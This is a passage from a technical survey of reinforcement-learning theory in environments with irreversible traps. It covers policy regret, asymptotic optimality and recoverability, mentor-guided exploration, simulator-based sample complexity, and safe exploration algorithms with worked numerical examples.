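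$$\max_y\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-f_t(y,\dots,y)\Big].$$

If the adversary ignores past actions, the two are equal, and low regret means that no constant action would have done much better. Against an adaptive adversary, low ordinary regret guarantees much less, because ordinary regret compares the player with someone who plays $y$ in every round while the adversary keeps reacting to the player's original actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret in this case.

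In the running example, let the loss be 1 minus the reward. Action $a$ would have reduced the loss by 1 in the first round. In later rounds the history already contains $b$, so both actions lose 1, and the ordinary regret is 1. If the player had chosen $a$ in every round, it would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is 1,000.

No player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and his co-authors prove this with an example that is essentially Heaven or Hell, in which the first action incurs no loss but determines every later loss. With two actions, the player has policy regret of at least $(T-1)/2$ but zero ordinary regret against some adversary of this kind.

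A positive result is possible if the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. The player can then take any standard bandit algorithm and repeat each action it recommends for $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau>m$. At the end of the batch, it reports the average loss to the algorithm as if only one round had passed. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary's memory contains only the current action, so the losses no longer depend on earlier mistakes. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

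$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

The middle term covers up to $m$ rounds per batch in which losses still depend on actions from before the batch, and the last term covers an incomplete final batch. For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, $R(J)$ is about $3.1\sqrt J$ with two actions. Over a million rounds with $\tau=100$, the bound is about 41,000 for $m=1$ and 131,000 for $m=10$. If $\tau$ grows like $T^{1/3}$, policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ for any fixed $m$, and the player doesn't need to know $m$.

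An adversary with a one-round memory can represent a cost of switching between actions, but to represent a trap it has to remember the fatal action until the end of the run. In the example, $m$ would have to be 999, and a long enough batch would fit into the 1,000 rounds only once. Arora and his co-authors compare bounded memory with an assumption in earlier work that the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes.

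### The same run under each definition

The table lists the scores for the learner that takes $b$ at step 1. In the row with resets, the learner takes $a$ from the second episode on.

| Definition | Reward earned in 1,000 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the starting state | 0 | 1,000 |
| Episodic regret with resets, $H=10$ | 990 | 10 |
| Episodic regret without resets, $H=10$ | 0 | 10 |
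| Sample complexity of exploration, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0 | 1 step |
| Discounted regret of He and colleagues, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0 | 10 |
| $\gamma$-regret of Liu and Su | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary regret in online learning | 0 | 1 |
| Policy regret | 0 | 1,000 |

There is a good argument for the low scores. When traps are possible, every learner has linear worst-case regret from the starting state, so we can't use that measure to tell which algorithms learn quickly from their data. We can use the forgiving definitions for this, and low regret under them isn't trivial to achieve. In a bandit, a learner that abandons the better arm after one unlucky pull still has linear regret under all of them, because it could do better at every later step by returning to that arm.

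The scores give little information about how much reward a learner will earn in an unbroken run. He and his co-authors acknowledge that an agent may get stuck in bad states early on, and that neither their regret bound nor a bound on sample complexity then ensures a good policy. They call this "the fundamental limitation" of online learning in discounted MDPs.

The scores can rank a learner that gets trapped above one that finds the best action. Suppose the starting state has 101 actions. One gives a reward of 1, 99 give nothing, and all 100 leave the learner in the starting state. The last action gives nothing and leads to the zero-reward trap. A learner that tries the 100 harmless actions in turn fails 49.5 times on average before finding the one with the reward, which it then repeats at every step. Its average $\gamma$-regret is 49.5, and it collects about 950 units of reward over 1,000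 steps. A learner that enters the trap at the first step collects nothing and has a $\gamma$-regret of 1.

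## Asymptotic optimality and recoverability in arbitrary environments

Asymptotic optimality is a counterpart, for environments that aren't MDPs, to regret measured from the learner's own state. In these environments the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. There may be no state to return to, so the diameter and the other measures of connectedness no longer apply. The learner knows only that the true environment belongs to some countable class, often the class of all computable environments (those a computer program could simulate).

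### Optimal from the current history

Let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, and let $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ be discount weights with a finite sum. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ as its normalised future reward. With chance included, this is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

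Let $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ be the highest value any policy attains from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment of the class, the difference $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ goes to zero along the histories the policy itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first $n$ steps goes to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy can make serious errors forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to zero.

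Neither definition penalises a learner for entering a trap. In Kosoy's two-state environment, a learner that takes action $b$ at the first step earns nothing afterwards. No policy could earn anything from there, so the difference is zero from step 2 on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal once it has entered a "hell" it can't escape. They think this is unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

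### Which agents are asymptotically optimal

Even this forgiving requirement is hard to meet. Suppose that action *up* gives a reward of $1/2$ and action *down* gives 0, and that $\gamma_k=0.99^k$. The next 29 steps always carry about a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so when an agent starts a block of 29 *downs*, its value falls short of the optimal value by about $1/8$. A strongly optimal deterministic agent must therefore never start such a block after some step $N$.

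A second environment is the same up to step $N$, but 29 consecutive *downs* after that step unlock a reward of 1 for every further *down*. The agent never discovers this and stays about a quarter below the optimum. Lattimore and Hutter use this argument to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for all deterministic computable environments, provided the discount weights are computable.

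Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting. One policy that achieves this usually acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step $k$, however, it starts a burst of $\log k$ random actions with probability $1/k$, which gives only about 14 bursts in the first million steps. With the weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, no policy is even weakly optimal, because half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. To test a plan properly, the agent would have to explore for as many steps as it has already taken.

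Posterior sampling also works in general environments. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, which is long enough to contain nearly all the remaining discount weight. They prove that the expected difference between $V^{*}$ and the agent's value goes to zero, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. The true environment keeps a positive share of the posterior, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how much reward the optimal policy yields. If another environment predicts a higher reward, the agent eventually draws that one too and tests the prediction.

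Posterior sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent completes each plan it begins. In one example, the agent has to keep testing a detour that might one day lead to a higher reward. After the first step of the detour, it would do better to turn back, but it takes the second step anyway. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

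A later agent, Inq, avoids the problem by deciding at each step whether to explore, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) report in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that Inq is strongly optimal for all computable environments if the discounting is geometric or similar. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility proof, which covers only deterministic policies. Cohen and colleagues also list posterior sampling as weakly optimal, though Leike and colleagues leave that question open.

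### Why a Bayesian agent with a fixed prior fails

Hutter conjectured that AIXI, the theoretical agent with a prior over all computable environments, was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. The key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

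Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example that contains no trap. Action 0 always gives a reward of $1/2$. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step $i$ onwards and nothing before that. The agent assigns probability $1/2$ to the possibility that action 1 never pays, and probability $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible starting step $i=0,1,2,\dots$ With $\gamma=0.9$, trying action 1 at step 0 and going back if it fails is worth

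$$\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times0.9\times\tfrac12=0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying.

If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that this action never gives a reward rises to $102/103$. Another try is then worth at most $\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455$, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the reward in fact starts at step 200, the agent loses half a unit of reward at every step from then on, although it could switch at any time.

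This is compatible with the earlier result that the Bayes-optimal policy succeeds on a class whenever some policy does. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the discounted version of that result uses a stronger notion of success, which requires the policy's value to approach the optimum on every infinite history, including histories the policy would never produce.

The usual remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes posterior sampling for AIXI, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes occasional random actions for Self-AIXI, a related agent that predicts the values of its own actions. The second paper finds that a 2023 attempt to prove Self-AIXI optimal relies on unjustified assumptions. If Self-AIXI takes random actions at a constant rate, it comes within a margin of the optimum that depends on that rate.

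### The recoverability assumption

Asymptotic optimality ignores any reward the learner lost on the way to its current position. To obtain a regret bound, Leike and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the environment. An environment $\nu$ with optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

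The first term is the expected value from step $t$ on for an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the start. The second is the corresponding value for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ for $t-1$ steps and then switches to the optimal one. For large $t$, the two must be almost equal, whatever $\pi$ was. Kosoy's environment does not meet this condition, because if $\pi$ takes action $b$ at the first step, the difference stays at 1.

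The assumption also depends on the discount weights. The repairable machine earns 1 per step while it runs. With $\gamma=0.99$, having a broken machine instead of a running one lowers the value by about 0.017 at any time step. An operator who never attempts a repair ends up with a broken machine, while a diligent one has a running machine five sixths of the time. The difference in the definition therefore converges to about 0.014, not zero, and the machine doesn't satisfy the assumption even though a repair takes only two steps on average.

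Leike and colleagues note that geometric discounting makes the recoverability assumption very strong, because the agent's horizon stays the same length and recovery would have to get faster as time goes on. If the horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating finite MDP is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state. They suggest the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. At step 10,000, 99 per cent of the remaining weight lies in about the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000 it lies in about the next 9,200. By then the difference for the machine has fallen to about 0.0007.

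Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, had earlier defined recoverability without discounting. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still attain the best long-run average reward. This isn't enough for a learner to reach that average, because recovery may take longer and longer. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, but a wrong action at step $k$ stops all rewards for $k$ steps. Even an agent with no earlier errors then averages only about $1/2$ at step $2k$. Every later error has a similar effect, however rare they become.

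They therefore also require fast recovery. An agent that has acted badly for $k$ steps must be able to catch up with one that has acted well, to within a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. They prove that for any countable class of such environments, a single policy attains the best average reward in all of them.

### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues use undiscounted regret, which is the highest expected total reward any policy attains over $m$ steps minus the learner's expected total. They prove that this regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable, the learner is asymptotically optimal in mean, the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

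The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary policy. The two usually have different histories at a late step, but recoverability makes the best achievable value nearly the same from both. The learner nearly attains that value by asymptotic optimality, and the other policy can't exceed it. So from some step $t_0$ on, the learner's expected discounted reward is less than $\varepsilon$ below the other policy's.

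The remaining step is to get from discounted rewards to plain totals. Let $n$ be the number of steps from $t_0$ to $m$ inclusive, and let $H$ be the number of steps after $m$ that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. The rival's expected total over the first $m$ steps then exceeds the learner's by at most

$$t_0+\varepsilon n+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}H .$$

The first term allows for losing all reward before $t_0$, the second for losing $\varepsilon$ per step after that, and the third for a learner that is behind at step $m$ and would have caught up only later. With $t_0=10{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the regret after a million steps is at most about 29,300, or 0.03 per step. For large $m$ the average loss is at most about $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like.

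This argument shows why the horizon must not grow too fast. If it grew in proportion to $t$, the third term would also be proportional to $m$, and the learner could spend a constant fraction of its time exploring. But for most MDPs the horizon has to grow for the environment to be recoverable. The theorem gives no rate, because $t_0$ depends on the unknown environment.

As a corollary, posterior sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of a countable class, under the same conditions on discounting. The converse of the theorem is false. In a bandit with one arm that pays 1 and another that pays 0, a learner that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses 20 units of reward in the first million steps. But with geometric discounting, its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum at each of those steps, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in mean.

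### When the optimal discounted policy has linear regret

An agent that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward is asymptotically optimal by definition, so it has sublinear regret under the theorem's conditions. Leike and colleagues remark that without recoverability even this agent may have linear regret, because it may accept a permanent loss for a short-term benefit.

The earlier machine earns 0.1 per step until its owner scraps it for a single reward of 1. At $\gamma=0.8$, the optimal discounted policy scraps it at the first step and collects 1 in total. Scrapping it at the last of $T$ steps gives the highest total, $0.1(T-1)+1$. The discounted policy's regret is therefore $0.1(T-1)$, or 99.9 over 1,000 steps, even though the owner knew everything about the machine.

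The absolute value in the definition of recoverability matters here because the optimal policy leaves the owner in a worse position than a suboptimal one. The optimal policy scraps the machine and leaves a value of 0, while a policy that keeps the machine leaves a value of 0.2, because the owner can still scrap it. A growing horizon doesn't help if the irreversible choice comes early. Under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the first step carries about 39 per cent of the total weight, so the optimal policy still scraps the machine at once.

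### Destroyed or incapacitated

If the environment isn't recoverable, asymptotic optimality can be dangerous. Leike and colleagues observed that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because one of them might contain "hidden treasure", and Cohen and colleagues later formalized this as a theorem.

They call an event accessible infinitely often if there is a situation that a computer program can recognise and that recurs forever, and a computable plan that causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ when the agent follows it for $k$ steps from that situation. The numbers $\varepsilon>0$ and $k$ must be the same each time. If no such situation and plan exist, the event becomes inaccessible.

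The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. Then, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is similar, but opportunities for the event must recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

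If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some means of destroying itself, though they acknowledge that the term doesn't suit a chess program.

The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose it carries out some plan $n-1$ times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Consider an alternative environment that matches the true one until the agent completes the plan for the $n$th time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never completes the plan that many times, so its observations are the same in both environments. In the alternative environment, it passes up a value of 1 infinitely often while its own value stays below 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.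 This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because the alternative is computable.

The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often from every recurring situation. If each attempt at some plan destroys the agent with probability at least 0.001, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is at most 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

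This negative result is stronger than the one for Heaven or Hell in one respect, because asymptotic optimality only requires the agent to do well from wherever it ends up. However, it does not establish when destruction happens, and it concerns only agents that must succeed in every computable environment. It does not apply if a designer can rule out the alternative environments in advance. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high.

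They conclude that their result in one sense justifies assuming ergodicity, used loosely to mean that the MDP is communicating, because a learner's prospects are so poor without that assumption. In another sense, the result undermines the practical relevance of theorems that depend on the assumption. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often performs only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real environments. The two conclusions are compatible, because needing an assumption to prove a theorem is no evidence that the assumption holds where the agent will operate.

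### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that aims only to do as well as a mentor. At each step it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. It has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's policy. It estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for bursts of every length, and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more.

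The paper proves that, under discounting with a bounded effective horizon, such as geometric discounting, the probability that Mentee defers goes to zero and its value in the limit is at least the mentor's. Deferral goes to zero because both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If Mentee kept deferring with a probability above some fixed level, it would gain an infinite amount. As the remaining information runs out, Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate, and it can then choose a policy at least as good.

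Both values in the second result are measured from Mentee's own history. If Mentee destroys itself, the mentor couldn't earn anything from that position either, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself by an action it chose.

The experiment with Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three exploring agents (posterior sampling, Inq and BayesExp), which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Because the mentor knew where the traps were, the experiment doesn't show how Mentee would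 do with a mentor who makes fatal mistakes.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) continue this line of work in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their pessimistic agent also hands control to a mentor when its own expected reward falls too low, and they prove a sublinear bound on its regret against its best mentor.

### Competence in "any environment"

One result seems to need neither a mentor nor recoverability. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, prove that an optimistic agent can operate with "some level of competence in any environment". The agent condenses its history into one of $S$ summaries and learns a value for each summary and action. Its regret against a reference policy $\pi$ is at most of order

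$$\big(\sqrt{SA}+\tau_\pi\big)T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau_\pi^{5}+\Delta\,T,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ measures how much relevant information the summaries lose.

The other quantity, $\tau_\pi$, is the averaging time of the reference policy. Let $\lambda_\pi$ be the policy's long-run average reward from the start, and $\lambda_\pi(h,T)$ its expected average over $T$ steps from history $h$. The averaging time is the smallest $\tau$ such that

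$$\big|\lambda_\pi(h,T)-\lambda_\pi\big|\le\frac{\tau}{T}\qquad\text{for all } h \text{ and } T .$$

In other words, the policy's expected total from any history may differ from $T\lambda_\pi$ by at most $\tau$, however long the run.

Their example is a service station where each customer pays 1 dollar on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs 0.50 dollars, while slow service is free and finishes with probability $1/2$ at each step. If any of the last twelve customers had to wait, the probability of an arrival falls from 1 to about 0.1 per step. Always serving fast earns 0.50 dollars per step in the long run. After a slow service, this policy needs about 120 steps to serve twelve more customers and bring the arrival probability back to 1. It earns about 0.05 dollars per step in the meantime, so its averaging time is roughly $0.45\times120=54$.

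The inequality must hold for all $h$, including histories that end in a trap. If $\tau_\pi$ is finite, the policy must earn the same long-run average from inside a trap as from the start, so $\lambda_\pi$ can't exceed the best average attainable in the trap. In Kosoy's environment, always taking $a$ earns 1 per step from the start and 0 after an earlier $b$, so its averaging time is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Always taking $b$ has a finite averaging time, but matching that policy's reward is trivial. The theorem therefore allows environments with traps, but it gives no guarantee relative to policies that avoid them.

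Averaging time is stricter than the bias span in this respect. The span is 0 in Kosoy's environment, although Dong and colleagues describe the two as essentially equivalent for an optimal policy. The span compares each state with its own gain, while the averaging time compares every history with the gain from the start.

A reference policy with finite averaging time can average at most what Ryabko and Hutter call the worst-case optimal value, which is the best average still attainable after the worst possible history. Suppose the service station's customers never forgot slow service. Once the station had lost its reputation, its best policy would be to serve slowly, with one customer about every 11 steps and earnings of about $0.09 per step. The bound would then compare the agent only with policies that earn at most $0.09 per step, although an agent that served every customer fast from the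 start would earn $0.50.

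## Guarantees from knowledge gained before acting

A learner in Heaven or Hell would have no regret if it could find out where each action leads before its first step. It might learn this from a simulator, from a map of the environment, or from regularities that let it judge a state it hasn't visited. Researchers can prove guarantees for a learner with such knowledge even in MDPs that contain traps, but these guarantees fail if the knowledge is wrong.

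### Learning from a simulator

A simulator, also called a generative model, returns a random next state for any state and action the user chooses. After sampling a step into hell, the user can still sample another action in the starting state, so discovering a trap takes some computation but loses no reward. Zurek and Chen study general MDPs with a simulator for this reason. Assuming known rewards, they ask how many samples are enough to find a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every state.

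For weakly communicating MDPs, the number of samples needed to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is of order $SA\,\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. A small example shows that the bias span isn't enough when there are traps. In the starting state, action 1 gives a reward of 1, then leads to a trap with probability $1/m$ and otherwise stays in the same state. Every reward in the trap is 0. Action 2 leads to a state that gives 0.5 forever. Action 2 is optimal and the span is 0, but a learner must sample action 1 about $m$ times to see the trap even once.

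They therefore add a bound $B$ on transient time. Under every deterministic policy and from every state, the learner must spend at most $B$ steps on average in transient states before it enters a recurrent class. In the example, a policy that always takes action 1 stays in the starting state for $m$ steps on average, so $B=m$. The number of samples needed is then of order

$$\frac{SA\,\big(B+\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

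again up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For 20 states, 5 actions, a span of 10, $B=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 100 million samples. A weakly communicating MDP with the same span needs about 100,000.

A rough calculation shows where $B/\varepsilon^2$ comes from. Suppose an action leaves the starting state once in $B$ tries on average. When it does, it leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and to a trap otherwise. Distinguishing it from an action that leads to the reward with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ departures, each of which takes about $B$ samples. In a weakly communicating MDP, how the learner leaves the transient states doesn't matter, because it always ends up in the same closed set.

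The algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, builds an estimated MDP from the results, and computes the best discounted policy for it, with a horizon of $12(B+\mathrm{sp}(h^{*}))/\varepsilon$ steps. The user must supply an upper bound on $B+\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})$. If that bound is too low, the algorithm can choose the fatal action even with perfect data. In the example, a discounted planner prefers action 1 unless its horizon exceeds $m+1$ steps. A user who sets the bound to 10, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, gets a horizon of 1,200 steps, so for $m=10{,}000$ the resulting policy takes action 1 until it falls into the trap. A simulator that omits the trap has the same effect, and more samples from it can't correct the error.

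Even with a correct simulator, the guarantee covers only expected gain. If the safe region gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the trap gives none, a policy within 0.05 of the optimum may still have a 10 per cent chance of ending up in the trap.

### Algorithms for multichain MDPs from 2026

Lee and Ryu study policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust action probabilities in the direction that increases reward. They prove a formula for this direction in multichain MDPs. It depends on the bias after each action in recurrent states and on the gain after each action in transient states, because the choices in transient states determine which region the learner ends up in. Their algorithm gives every action a probability of at least $\alpha$. They prove that it converges to the best policy satisfying this constraint and bound the number of simulator samples it needs. The bound grows like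 $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ if the user knows a certain constant of the MDP and $1/\varepsilon^{12}$ otherwise, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ for Zurek and Chen.

The requirement that every action have positive probability is harmless when the learner faces a dangerous choice only once. In Heaven or Hell, the best policy that meets it reaches heaven with probability $1-\alpha$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to 0. But in Kosoy's two-state environment, a policy that takes the fatal action $b$ with any positive probability at each step eventually enters the trap. Lee and Ryu's theorem still holds there but guarantees nothing useful, because every policy they consider has a gain of 0, while always taking $a$ has a gain of 1. They point out that neural networks with the commonly used softmax output layer also give every action a positive probability.

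*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* avoids this problem with an algorithm that is given the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. From the graph, the algorithm finds communicating subsystems, which are groups of states that the learner can travel between without leaving the group if it avoids certain actions. It learns the best gain within each subsystem, then treats each one as a single state where the learner can stay for good or leave by a particular exit. For the robot that can wait in the hall, the hall is one subsystem and the pair of rooms is the other. Staying in the hall is worth 0.8 per step and leaving is worth 0.5, so the robot stays.

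The paper proves that the estimates converge to the optimal gain with probability 1 and that the algorithm's policies are optimal after a finite time. Two further algorithms aim for near-optimal gain and near-optimal bias. In preliminary experiments, both collected more reward than the first algorithm before settling into their long-run behaviour.

The data may come from a simulator or several runs, because a single run may never reach every relevant part of the MDP. A robot that knows the graph can safely explore the hall, but it must leave the hall to find out what the rooms yield. If the graph omits a transition out of a subsystem, the learner may fall into a trap while exploring a region that the algorithm treats as closed. The paper suggests that a learner could discover the graph by exploring, but doing so in a single run would expose it to the traps again.

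The linear regret in Heaven or Hell arises because the learner must continue from whatever state each trial leads to. Multichain structure alone doesn't rule out low regret, since all three results allow traps, but it can increase the number of samples needed, as the dependence on $B$ shows.

### Exploration with a guaranteed way back

A learner without a simulator can avoid many traps by visiting only states from which it expects to be able to return. Moldovan and Abbeel make this precise for a learner with a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. The learner leaves a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time $\tau$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if some single return policy satisfies

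$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the learner reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_\tau \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\Big]\ge\delta ,$$

where the probability also takes into account where the outbound policy has led by time $\tau$.

The definition applies to policies because a list of safe states isn't enough. If each crossing of a bridge destroys the robot with probability 0.01, a policy that crosses once leaves the robot intact with probability 0.99, but one that crosses 100 times leaves it intact with probability 0.37.

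Planning with average transition probabilities is also not enough. Suppose a robot must climb a slope to get home, and it believes there is an even chance that every attempt will succeed or every attempt will fail. In the averaged MDP, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually, when in fact it has a 0.5 probability of being stuck.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by reduction from 3SAT. In their construction, the learner leaves home and must pass through a series of clauses to return. At each clause it chooses one of three literals, and it can continue only if that literal is true in the actual world. If the learner considers all truth assignments equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies every clause.

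Their practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans in the averaged MDP but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\{0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\}\big],$$

where $P$ is the uncertain transition probability and $\bar p$ is its average. They prove that the resulting value never exceeds the true probability of return. For a slope that is climbable with probability $q$, the penalty is $-2q(1-q)$. The value $v$ at the foot of the slope then satisfies

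$$v=-2q(1-q)+q+(1-q)\,v,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad v=2q-1 .$$

At $q=0.9$ the bound is 0.8, so the algorithm assumes twice the true probability of failure. At $q=0.5$ the bound is 0, while the averaged MDP without a penalty gives 1.

The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest bound, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most among those that keep the bound at or above $\delta$. This second problem is a constrained MDP, in which the planner maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Linear programming solves both problems efficiently.

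Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. They measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty (entropy) about terrain height.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
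| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a constraint of 0.98 based only on the averaged MDP did no better.

The safety level applies to each decision rather than to the whole run, because the algorithm plans again after every step and takes its current state as the new home. If each of 100 decisions carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the rover would survive them all with probability 0.13. The guarantee also depends on the rover's belief. A rover that is 99 per cent sure it can climb a certain kind of slope will descend it at $\delta=0.98$, even if it can actually climb only half of such slopes.

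Requiring a way back also stops the learner from taking one-way passages to better regions. If the hall yields 0.8 per step and the rooms 0.9, a learner that satisfies the constraint stays in the hall and earns 0.1 less per step than it could, forever.

### Inferring safety from similar states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* replaces the belief over MDPs with an assumption that similar states are similarly safe. The learner knows the deterministic transitions but not the function $r(s)$, which measures how safe each state is. It must keep $r(s)$ above a threshold $r_{\min}$. It starts with a small set of safe states that it can travel between, and it knows a limit $L$ on how fast $r$ can change between states. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, turns noisy measurements into a range of plausible values of $r(s)$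 for each state.

If $\underline r(s')$ is the lower end of the range at an accepted state $s'$, the algorithm certifies a state $s$ as meeting the threshold when

$$\underline r(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge r_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states. The learner may enter a certified state only if it can reach it in one step from the accepted states and return to them through certified states.

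Suppose the threshold is 0, $L=1$, and the lower bound at square A, the only accepted square, is 2.5. Paths run in both directions between A and B and between B and C. The learner can also drop from A to a ledge D, whose only exit leads to E, and a path leads from E back to A.

| Square | Distance from A | Inferred lower bound | One step from A | Certified way back | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
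| B | 1 | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | no | yes | no |
| D | 1 | 1.5 | yes | no | no |
| E | 3 | −0.5 | no | yes | no |

The ledge meets the threshold, but its only way out passes through E, which the algorithm hasn't certified. The learner therefore goes to B and measures there. Suppose the new lower bound at B is 2.2 and E is at distance 2 from B. The bound for E rises to 0.2, so the algorithm certifies it. The learner can now return from D, and C is one step from B, so the algorithm adds C and D in the second expansion. It can't add E until the third, because the learner can reach E only from D.

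The SafeMDP algorithm selects from the states where a favourable measurement could certify a new state as safe, and measures the one where its estimate is most uncertain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure, it never visits an unsafe state. It also finds the entire region that a learner could safely explore, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

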